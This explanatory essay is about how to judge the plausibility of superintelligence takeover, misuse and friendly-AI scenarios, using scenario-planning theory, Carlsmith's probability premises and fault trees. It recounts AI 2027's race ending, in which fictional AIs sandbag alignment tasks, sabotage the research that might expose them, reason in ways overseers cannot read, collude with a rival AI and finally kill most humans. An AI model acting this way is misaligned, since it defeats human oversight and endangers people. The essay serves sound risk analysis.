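# Judging whether stories of hostile, misused or friendly superintelligence are plausible

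## What these stories are and what "plausible" means

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Nobody has built one, so people argue about its effects on the world mostly by telling stories. These stories are called scenarios, and each describes one possible future step by step. Some end with AI systems in control of human affairs, some with people using AI to do terrible harm, and some with a world much better than today's. Governments have begun to use scenarios in their planning, while critics dismiss many of them as fantasy.

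### Three kinds of story

In a takeover story, AI systems gain lasting control over the most important decisions, against human wishes. For example, a company trains a system that picks up a hidden goal during training, and a government anxious to stay ahead of its rivals puts the system in charge of power grids and weapons. By the time people try to switch it off, it has copied itself to computers they do not control.

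In a misuse story, people deliberately use AI to cause great harm or seize power. For example, a developer publishes a capable model that anyone can download, and a small group uses it to work on a pathogen, which no expert would have helped them do. The group releases the pathogen long before anyone has a vaccine.

A friendly story ends well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, used the term "friendly AI" for a very capable AI that reliably acts for the good of humanity. In one such story, researchers learn how to give an AI goals that match what humanity wants, and they do so before anyone builds a superintelligence without such goals. The system they build cures most diseases and leaves people free to decide how to live.

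Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. It has to fail for a takeover story to happen and succeed for a friendly one. Misuse can happen either way, since an AI that does exactly as its user asks is more useful to a user with bad aims. The important quantity for misuse is uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI, compared with the tools they had before. It doesn't depend on how alarming the AI's answers look. If someone has a 2% chance of success with textbooks and a search engine, and a 10% chance with an AI as well, the uplift is eight percentage points.

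Takeover stories usually involve power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. They also depend on the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The takeoff may be fast or slow, and a single AI, company or state might come out of it with a lead large enough to dominate the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.

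Every story contains a few necessary steps, which are claims without which the outcome would not follow, along with details that could change freely. In the takeover example above, the system's hidden goal is a necessary step, but control of the power grids is not, because control of something else might have worked as well.

### Possible, plausible and probable

In *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* (2006), van der Helm complained that people who study the future for a living often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. He thought they would have a clearer idea of what they were working towards if they kept the words distinct.

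An event is possible if it contradicts nothing we know. No law of physics forbids a hobbyist's laptop from becoming superintelligent overnight, so that is possible, but nobody can name a mechanism by which it would happen. A plausible story has such mechanisms, and what we know about how things work supports it well enough that we should take it seriously. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2014) sets the threshold at enough evidence for a scenario to count as "occurrable". Probability is how likely an event is, and a plausible event can be improbable. For example, everyone knows how houses catch fire, but a particular house is unlikely to burn down this year.

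To most specialists, the word "scenario" implies plausibility. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed the definitions in the scholarly literature and found less confusion than people in the field often claim. They define a scenario as a story about the future that is both possible and plausible and belongs to a set of alternatives. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, similarly defines a scenario as a plausible description based on coherent and internally consistent assumptions, and neither definition requires a probability.

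Ordinary users may not keep plausibility and probability apart. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this with a simulated planning exercise during the coronavirus pandemic. Some participants considered further waves of the virus in the United Kingdom, and others considered the country's housing market. The experimenters asked each participant for extreme values of outcomes, such as the number of deaths, that were either "probable", "plausible" or "surprising". The "probable" and "plausible" groups gave values that did not differ significantly, while the "surprising" group gave more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis found that participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

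One experiment on familiar topics does not settle how people read stories about AI, but the explanation Derbyshire and colleagues offer also applies to those stories. They cite earlier research in which people judged a scenario plausible when it fitted what had happened before. Superintelligence has no precedent, so a reader who goes by feel will tend to find every story about it implausible, or will borrow an unsuitable precedent. Readers can avoid this by asking for the mechanism behind each necessary step.

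### Why planners leave the probabilities out

Scenario planning is older than the debate about AI. The French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military took it up in the 1950s, and Shell brought it into business in the 1970s (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026, *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*). Scenario planners describe a few contrasting futures and often refuse to say how likely each one is.

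They have decent reasons. A probability reflects what the person assigning it knows, and where knowledge is thin, a low number can lead people to ignore an extreme outcome. It is also unclear where the numbers would come from. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) describes two faulty shortcuts. One is to call a result likely because most published models show it. This works only if the models are a fair sample of everything that could happen, and nobody has reason to think they are. The other is to ask experts, whose confidence is weak evidence unless they have a record of knowledge on the specific question. In one climate study that Betz discusses, the experts' degrees of belief violated the rules of probability.

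Climate researchers have disagreed over whether scenarios used for planning should come with probabilities. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions, was highly unlikely, and that experts should attach best-estimate probabilities to all emissions scenarios because users would otherwise make up their own. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, agreed that RCP8.5 was not among the most likely scenarios but objected that a single set of probabilities can give decision makers a false sense of certainty. They preferred to look for actions that work across many scenarios, and to decide in advance which warning signs should trigger a change of course. This is sensible advice for a sea wall that takes decades to plan and must last fifty years or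 more.

But when scenarios come without probabilities, a policymaker cannot tell a remote "tail event" from a "clear and present danger", as Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) point out in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*. Investors are even worse off, because they need probabilities to value an asset. Its value today is the sum of its possible future payments, each discounted for the wait and multiplied by its probability. Financial planners also leave probabilities out quite often, but people who use their scenarios can judge how severe each one is from decades or even centuries of market data. Climate planners and people planning for superintelligence have no such record.

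Rebonato and colleagues therefore estimate rough probabilities in two ways. The first starts from economists' views about the right climate policy and adjusts for governments' tendency to ignore them. The second assumes as little as possible beyond the current carbon price and some limits on what societies will spend. The two methods give similar results, including a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C of warming by 2100, partly because they share those limits and a climate model. Even so, the exercise can draw on an actual carbon price, and it is hard to name an equivalent for superintelligence.

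Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reject the choice between plausibility and probability and tentatively propose that planners combine them. That seems right for AI, because the people who must decide how much to spend on prevention will weigh likelihoods even if nobody gives them figures. If they also take "plausible" to mean "probable", as the participants in the experiment did, they will infer a probability even if the planner doesn't give one.

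### What a story is for

How much evidence a story needs depends on what its author wants to do with it. The typology of van Notten et al. (2003) is partly meant to help planners choose a kind of scenario study that suits their goal and resources. A climate researcher writing in Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality* uses RCP8.5 to study what happens as the Earth passes successive temperature thresholds, but does not believe it is our inevitable future. The scenario's likelihood hardly matters for that work, but it matters a good deal to a city deciding how high to build a sea wall.

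An illustration needs only one workable path to show that something could happen, so objecting that the path is unlikely misses the point. If a necessary step cannot work, the illustration fails, but the idea behind it may survive because there may be other paths. Betz makes this point with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its safety group argued that no consistent theory allowed for microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Betz grants that the accelerator is presumably safe, but says that perhaps nobody had yet thought of such a theory.

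A forecast needs a defensible probability. AI 2027, a detailed takeover scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives dates for its events, so readers can reasonably hold it to this standard.

A recommendation must be achievable, and good if achieved. Betz counts inferring "feasible" from "possible" among the fallacies of scenario reasoning. This mistake is easy to make with a friendly story because the ending is so attractive. AI 2040: Plan A, a hopeful scenario, is called a plan in its title.

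Each scenario in a planning set needs to be internally consistent, and the set needs to cover a range of possibilities. Whoever uses the set must also consider every scenario in it. In 2015 a German auditor estimated that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between 29.9 and 77.4 billion euros, depending on the scenario. The energy companies had reserves of 38.3 billion. The economics minister announced that the reserves were sufficient, but they covered only the scenarios near the low end of the range.

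### The British government's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a set of scenarios for planning and does not estimate how likely they are. The office, which advises the British government on science, wants departments to test their policies against five different futures. It built the first version in 2023 with more than 70 experts, who began by choosing five "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly to the future of AI and that nobody can predict. For each factor they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that made no sense together, which left 13. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

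For the 2026 update, the office rewrote the scenarios and split off a sixth uncertainty. The six are capability, distribution (who has access to the best models), security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each. A low score on security means that AI systems often escape control or that malicious use is widespread.

"Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 on capability, meaning their AI is about equally able. "Slow Burn" scores 3 on distribution and 4 on security, and defenders mostly keep pace with attackers. "Open Frontier" scores 5 on distribution. Its freely available models have nearly caught up with the best, and malicious use spreads faster than the defences, so it is a story of misuse without superintelligence. "Take-Off" has the highest score for capability and the lowest for security and cooperation. Its leading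 AI has concealed goals and control over critical systems, though the narrative for 2030 does not describe a completed takeover. "Augmented Growth", the happiest of the five, has AI that matches most people at most mental tasks and outperforms them only in certain domains. That falls short of superintelligence, so the set contains no story of friendly superintelligence.

The Government Office for Science's five scenarios would make poor forecasts. The office deliberately left out any action by the British government so that departments could try out their own. The scenarios also overlap and do not cover every possibility, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. A more serious worry for planning is what Betz calls reduction to extremes. When several things are uncertain, a handful of scenarios cannot represent all the possibilities between them, so a policy that works in all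 five may fail in a sixth. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, but the office itself notes that law, cost or distrust could limit the use of even a very capable system.

### The objection from science fiction

Many people's first reaction to a takeover story is that it resembles a film they have seen. Heffernan makes a scholarly version of this objection in *Orga is not Mecha*. She argues that the claim that superintelligent machines threaten human existence comes from fiction, not science, and that the fear is therefore irrational. In her view, fear of autonomous machines also serves a psychological purpose, because it takes the place of responsibility for the damage that a resource-intensive industry does to society and the environment.

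A mechanism's resemblance to fiction is not evidence for or against it, because novelists choose events that make a good plot. Long before anyone went to the Moon, they were writing about Moon journeys and time machines, and nobody could have learned from the novels which would work. Heffernan may be right about why some people hold the belief, but it could still be true.

Her objection applies more to readers than to the stories. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whom Derbyshire and colleagues quote, observed that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine scenarios for it. Someone who has watched robots rebel on screen since childhood can easily picture a takeover and may mistake that ease for evidence. Another reader may dismiss the story because it resembles those films. Neither reader has examined any of the steps a takeover would require.

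Another complaint is that storytellers offer fiction instead of an argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. One of the book's three parts is a story about an invented AI named Sable. That story only needs to be coherent to serve as an illustration. But the book's title is a claim about every case, which no single illustration can support. The claim has to rest on the book's general arguments, which the critics call vague and untestable.

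Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, extend the charge to the academic literature. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims, often with no support, and many descriptions of AI in human terms. They conclude that the futures these papers describe cannot be proven or disproven, only judged more or less plausible. That is true of a whole future, but some of its steps can be tested, such as whether a present-day system resists being shut down. Their sample is limited to peer-reviewed papers found in two databases in September 2024, and they note that most of the debate takes place in blogs, books and commentaries.

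## Breaking a takeover story into steps and combining their probabilities

A takeover story may run to tens of thousands of words, and most of them have no bearing on whether the outcome is plausible. A reader who wants to judge the story should first reduce it to its necessary steps. Nearly every takeover story has these five:

- Capability: someone builds AI that is able enough to take control away from people.
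- Motive: the AI has goals that lead it to seek control against human wishes.
- Failure of correction: the people who could retrain the AI or switch it off do not do so in time.
- Route to power: the AI has some way to get from a computer to control over things that matter, such as money, weapons or factories.
- Failure of resistance: governments, companies and other AIs do not stop it.

To find out whether a detail belongs on the list, suppose that it is false and see whether the outcome could still follow.

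The probability of each step also depends on how broadly it is worded. "A committee votes 6–4 to keep the system running" is very unlikely to come true exactly as written. "The people who could switch the system off leave it on" is more probable because it covers that vote and many other ways of making the same mistake. But no evidence could count against a step as broad as "something goes wrong", so the best wording is the broadest one that somebody could still argue against.

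*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that each step needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment in which an AI lies to its testers supports the step about motive but doesn't show whether the same AI could take over a factory. Writers on the subject often don't give evidence for each step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes a lack of concrete accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe, and supplies some as flowcharts.

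### The race ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent takeover story and a good one to practise on. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then scrapped it and started again many times. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but still describe much of the result as guesswork. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The story branches at one point into a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control, and a "race" ending, in which they lose it.

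The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. China steals one of them, Agent-2, early in 2027, and the two countries are soon in an open race. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 develops drives to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it quietly sabotages the research that might expose it.

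OpenBrain's safety team finds inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. It gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests that it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal workings also pick up signs of deception and takeover plans, but the probes are known for false alarms. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company set up a joint committee to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

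In the race ending, Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the best adviser officials have ever had, and they give it more and more autonomy. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons. The Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing, and both countries let their AIs run new economic zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The governments think it will serve both nations, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 finds people in the way of its expansion and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

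| Necessary step | How it happens in the story | What could change without altering the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates AI research and surpasses the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027 | The date, the company, the number of copies, the theft of Agent-2 |
| Motive | Training rewards success and the appearance of honesty, and Agent-4 acquires drives that conflict with its instructions | The particular drives, provided that power would help with them |
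| Failure of correction | The evidence is inconclusive, a competitor is close behind, and the committee keeps Agent-4 running | The leak, the committee, the margin of the vote, the nationality of the competitor |
| Route to power | Officials trust Agent-5's advice and let it direct weapons and factories | The economic zones, the arms race, the form of the peace deal |
| Failure of resistance | Nobody with the means to stop the AIs understands in time what they are doing | The biological weapons, the date of the attack |

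The takeover does not depend on the biological weapons, though they are the most memorable part of the story. According to *AI 2027*, humans probably last had a plausible chance of controlling their future in December 2027, more than two years before the attack. The killing is a necessary step only in estimating the probability of extinction.

The race ending requires alignment to fail in both countries, which is easy to miss. In 2028 only the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, fully understands what Agent-5 is up to. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, so it makes a deal with Agent-5 and keeps quiet. If it had been loyal to its developers, it could have warned them.

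From Agent-3 onwards, OpenBrain's systems in the scenario reason partly in long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that an efficient artificial language would serve their purposes equally well, as would English that training had made to look harmless. But if the AIs still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". So the necessary claim is that people can't follow the AIs' reasoning, and the strings of numbers are only one way that could happen.

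The AI's route to power also requires less persuasive skill than it seems to. Agent-5 is a superhuman persuader, but *AI 2027* includes a note that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is fair, because the officials in the story already want to believe that the system is safe. But the story then depends more on people failing to correct the AI, because an AI with ordinary persuasive skill can get its way only if the people in charge have already discounted a front-page warning.

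### Comparing takeover stories by their assumptions

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?*, compared seven earlier takeover stories. The stories range from "Brain-in-a-box", in which a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else and takes over, to the first part of "What failure looks like", in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they no longer control their future, even though no AI attacks them.

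For each story, Clarke and Martin set out four assumptions: which decisions people have to get wrong, how strong the pressure is to deploy AI despite the dangers, how powerful the AI must be to take over, and how far people can correct its misbehaviour through small fixes as problems appear. These assumptions trade off against one another. In "Brain-in-a-box" the AI must be able to seize the world starting from almost nothing, but people need to make only one or two mistakes, because they have no time for more. In the slow stories the AI can be much weaker, since people give it power voluntarily, but the storyteller has to explain why so many people go on deploying a dangerous technology for years, sometimes after a series of small disasters.

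A critic of takeover stories therefore needs more than one objection. "AI will not improve that quickly" works against "Brain-in-a-box" but not against the slow stories. "People would notice and stop" works against the slow stories, but in the fast ones nobody has time to notice. Defenders also cannot combine the most modest assumption from each story, because there is no takeover if progress is slow, people are careful and small fixes work.

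*AI 2027* combines features of the fast and slow takeover stories. Its AIs improve within months, as in the fast stories, but officials under competitive pressure give them power, as in the slow ones. Whether AI really improves that fast is a separate question with its own evidence.

Clarke and Martin also cite a survey aimed at leading researchers in AI safety and governance. The respondents estimated that "Brain-in-a-box" and the two parts of "What failure looks like" together cover about half of all existential catastrophes from AI. If they are right, refuting all three stories would address about half the risk. These estimates are the opinions of people who work on the problem, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

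### Drawing the steps as a fault tree

A list of steps describes one story at a time, but a fault tree, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear power stations, can describe many at once. The accident goes at the top, and the events that could cause it branch out below. Engineers join events with an AND gate if the accident requires all of them, and with an OR gate if any one of them is enough. If two events are independent and each has a 30% chance of happening, the chance that both happen (AND) is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and the chance that at least one happens (OR) is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%.

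Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is superintelligent. The catastrophe requires six conditions, all joined by AND:

- It is possible for AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
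- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not adopt safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

Blocking any one of these prevents the catastrophe. Lower down, OR gates show the different ways to satisfy a condition. The AI that starts the process could have a new design or be a simulation of a human brain. The simulation has its own AND gate, because someone would have to scan the brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run it. Attempts to make the goals safe could fail because nobody tried, because the theory was wrong, because of a coding error or because of sabotage. Most of the branches also include an "other" box for causes that nobody has thought of, which a story told from beginning to end can't include.

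The choice of gate can matter as much as any probability. Some safety measures go into an AI before its takeoff and others apply during it, and nobody knows whether one kind could make up for the failure of the other. Barrett and Baum label that gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each reading. With the 30% figures above, someone who thought the two readings equally likely would get an average of 30%, even though the true answer is probably close to either 9% or 51%. They also describe one gate inconsistently. They first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the finished superintelligence fails, but then restate this so that both have to fail. They must mean the second version, since an AI that takes off and remains locked up has not gained an advantage over anybody.

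Barrett and Baum's tree continues past a takeover. For the purposes of the model, they assume that humanity's loss of control is not a catastrophe in itself, and that a catastrophe occurs only if the AI then does something terrible. They assign no probabilities, because they thought that estimating so many uncertain quantities rigorously would take far more research.

### Carlsmith's six premises

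In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for a takeover by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
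| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such AI | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build AI that would do so but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
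| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value of humanity's possible future | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. This is valid however closely the steps are connected, because each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, and the probability of A and B is always the probability of A times the probability of B given A. People sometimes object that probabilities can be multiplied only when events are independent, but that restriction applies to unconditional probabilities.

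Carlsmith's 65% for capability comes from his own forecast and other people's research. He doesn't argue for it in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own number. A reader who is certain that such AI will exist by 2070 can use 100%, which raises the total to 7.9%.

He assigns 80% to incentives because he expects planning and an understanding of power to be useful for many tasks. He leaves 20% for the possibility that people will mostly use collections of specialised systems that have neither.

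Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of alignment is the most debatable figure. He expects that a perfectly aligned system would be very hard to build, but the premise concerns only whether a system would seek power in situations it actually meets. An imperfect system might never do so, particularly if its owners limit its abilities and monitor it. The premise also requires that developers find the dangerous version attractive. An AI could make itself attractive by pretending to be safe, but he was unsure how common such pretence would be, especially with people watching for it.

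Damage of $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith puts the chance of this much damage at 65% because the argument has by then assumed that dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones and that people want to use them. But he also expects smaller accidents to come first and make people more careful. The next premise, that humans lose power entirely, is a much more extreme outcome, so he gives it only 40%. The final 95% is mostly a value judgement, and he admits that he had not thought about it much. Someone who cares only about whether a takeover happens can leave it out and stop at 5.4%.

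These premises do not exactly match the five steps at the start of this section. Carlsmith's premise about alignment covers motive and part of the failure of correction, and his premise about humanity losing power covers the route to power and the failure of resistance. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides his argument differently, separating the claim that some capable AI will have goals that conflict with ours from the claim that this AI will seek power to achieve them. This is useful because a person can easily accept the first claim and doubt the second.

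In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his total had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the individual premises, but raising both of the 40% figures to 56% would be enough to double the total. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worries that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already take the danger seriously.

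With so much variation, the 5% is weak evidence about the size of the risk. The breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people whose totals are 1% and 30% can compare their figures for each step and may find they disagree only about how hard alignment is.

### Adding up separate routes

Each added step makes a takeover story less likely, but there may be many such stories. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, made this argument in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). An AI might escape from its developers, or they might release it on purpose. It might gain power through a single large leap in ability, or many AIs might gradually gain power together. An AI can also do catastrophic harm without a decisive strategic advantage. Showing that one of these routes is unlikely therefore doesn't show that they all are.

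Suppose there are five independent routes to takeover, each with a 5% chance of succeeding. The chance that all five fail is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%, although each would be easy to dismiss alone.

The weak point is the assumption that the routes are independent. Nearly all of them require an AI that is both capable and misaligned, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone deploys such an AI, and that if someone does, each of the five routes has an independent 25% chance of working. Each route still has a 5% chance overall (0.20 × 0.25), but the chance that at least one works is 0.20 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or about 15%. Adding more routes could never raise it above 20%. If the routes all depended on exactly the same conditions, the total would be 5%, the same as for one route.

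Sotala's argument therefore works best against someone who attacks a single route to power, for example by showing that an AI could not secretly build a weapon. It helps little with the earlier steps. Carlsmith's premise about humanity losing power already covers every route, because it refers to power-seeking "in aggregate". A reader who finds many plausible routes should raise that premise's 40%, since adding them to the final 5% would count them twice. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes that break one of his other premises, such as a takeover by AI that nobody had a strong incentive to build. He would add a percentage point or two for those.

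The factors also differ between routes to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the same set of factors, such as capability, autonomy and access, for every kind of AI catastrophe. An AI needs autonomy to cause a catastrophe on its own, but people can do great harm with a system that has very little.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman published experiments on how people judge the probability of combined events. In the most famous one, they described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken, very bright, and deeply concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. This mistake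 is now known as the conjunction fallacy.

Professionals make this mistake too. At a 1982 conference on forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman asked some attendees how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The average estimate for the invasion and the break together was more than three times as high as for the break alone. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this way of judging likelihood the simulation heuristic.

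Many details in *AI 2027* work like the invasion of Poland, making the next event easier to believe by giving it a cause. The committee votes as it does because of the Chinese competitor, and Agent-4 survives to design its successor because of that vote. But each added detail also lowers the probability that everything happens as written, which is practically zero by the end.

Any detailed story about the next five years, even one in which little happens, has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, so the improbability of a detailed takeover story is no argument against the possibility of a takeover. *AI 2027* presents its story as one of many possible futures. The conjunction fallacy is a reason to distrust the conviction such a story produces, and to estimate the probabilities of its main steps without the details.

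Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggests a way of doing this. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the combination. When asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, only 25% did. Carlsmith's figures also become clearer as counts. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 650 have the AI he describes by 2070, and in 520 of those people have strong incentives to use it. Safe systems are much harder to build in 208 of those 520, the damage passes $1 trillion in 135 of those 208, and humanity loses power in 54 of those 135. Picturing the 135 futures as a group makes it harder to forget that the probability of the last step applies only to them.

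### Why a long list of steps can give too low a number

Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint. He named the "multiple-stage fallacy", which is dividing an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a very small number. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, and so a 2% chance overall. Trump's win doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But a candidate who has survived four stages is clearly stronger than people had assumed, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

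Carlsmith, citing Yudkowsky, lists three ways his own method could go wrong. One is that people may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose, using his figures, that there is a 40% chance that alignment is hard and a 65% chance of great damage if it is. If great damage happens only when alignment is hard, its overall chance is 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. Someone who forgets to assume that alignment is hard will estimate the chance of damage at 26% rather than 65%, then multiply by 40% again and get about 10% instead of the correct 26%.

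People are also reluctant to say that anything is nearly certain, and this lowers the combined probability more as the number of premises grows. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 50% give less than 2%. An author who never goes above 80% can make any conclusion look improbable by splitting it into enough premises. Finally, the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false, so the product may cover only part of the risk.

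Carlsmith tried to check for these problems by restating his argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. This is a weak check because, as he acknowledges, he deliberately made his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Multiplying can still be right. Some outcomes require many things to go a certain way, and an author who states the argument in one or two premises has only hidden the rest. Listing routes instead of stages is no safer, because it has its own bias. In an experiment Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, people estimated on average that natural causes account for 58% of deaths. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average figures added up to 73%. For the same reason, someone who estimates five routes to a takeover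 separately will probably get too high a total.

Both charges of bias can be correct, because they apply to different ways of judging a story. The conjunction fallacy makes estimates too high when people judge a vivid story as a whole, while the multiple-stage fallacy makes them too low when people break the story into steps and multiply the probabilities. A reader can use both methods and compare the results. If the story as a whole feels 50% likely and the product is 2%, at least one of the figures is wrong, and the step to check is the one where the reader's confidence drops most.

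### Losing to a better chess player

Some defenders of takeover stories think much of this step-by-step analysis is unnecessary. Yudkowsky has long argued that a person playing a far stronger chess player can be confident of losing without being able to predict any of the opponent's moves. A person who could predict them would play just as well as the opponent. Likewise, he argues, nobody can say how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but this is no reason to doubt that it would.

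The argument is correct about chess. Under the standard rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points, whichever openings they choose. The argument also shows why a common objection to takeover stories, that a particular plan in the story would fail, is a poor one. The stronger player would have seen the flaw too and chosen a different plan.

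But the chess argument makes several assumptions. One is that the two sides want incompatible outcomes. This is the step about motive, and in chess the rules guarantee it. Another is that there is good evidence that one side is stronger at the game in question. In chess that evidence is a record of past games, but there is no record of contests between a superintelligence and humanity.

The game must also be one in which greater skill wins. At noughts and crosses, even the best player can only draw with a careful child. Chess rewards calculation because both players see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. A takeover would also depend on physical things. Carlsmith observes that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and experiments, which even a very capable AI would take time to acquire. The starting position matters too. A grandmaster who starts without a queen and both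 rooks may well lose to a decent club player, and an AI that starts on a few monitored computers has a bigger handicap than a missing queen. Humans can also do things that no chess player can, such as shutting down their opponent or asking another AI for help.

*AI 2027* makes the same comparison with chess when its AIs become more capable than the best humans in most fields. It still describes the AI's moves, because the project would lose much of its value if it said only that the AI had found a way to win. This was the right choice, because a described route shows readers what the AI starts with and which people have to cooperate. Whether the comparison with chess is a good one depends on these facts.

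Even a reader who fully accepts the argument should apply it only to the last part of the story. In Carlsmith's calculation, it would raise the chance of humanity losing power from 40% to 100%, and the total from about 5% to about 13%. To get a higher total, the reader would have to argue that capable AI is more likely to arrive, that it is harder to align, or that people are more likely to deploy it and let it do serious damage.

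## Checking how fast the story lets AI improve

The speed of AI improvement affects more of a story than the step about capability. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI surpasses human AI researchers in September 2027 and the best humans at every mental task by the end of that year. If this had taken twenty years instead of a few months, the committee that voted on Agent-4 could have waited for better evidence.

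### Why a sudden takeover needs a fast takeoff

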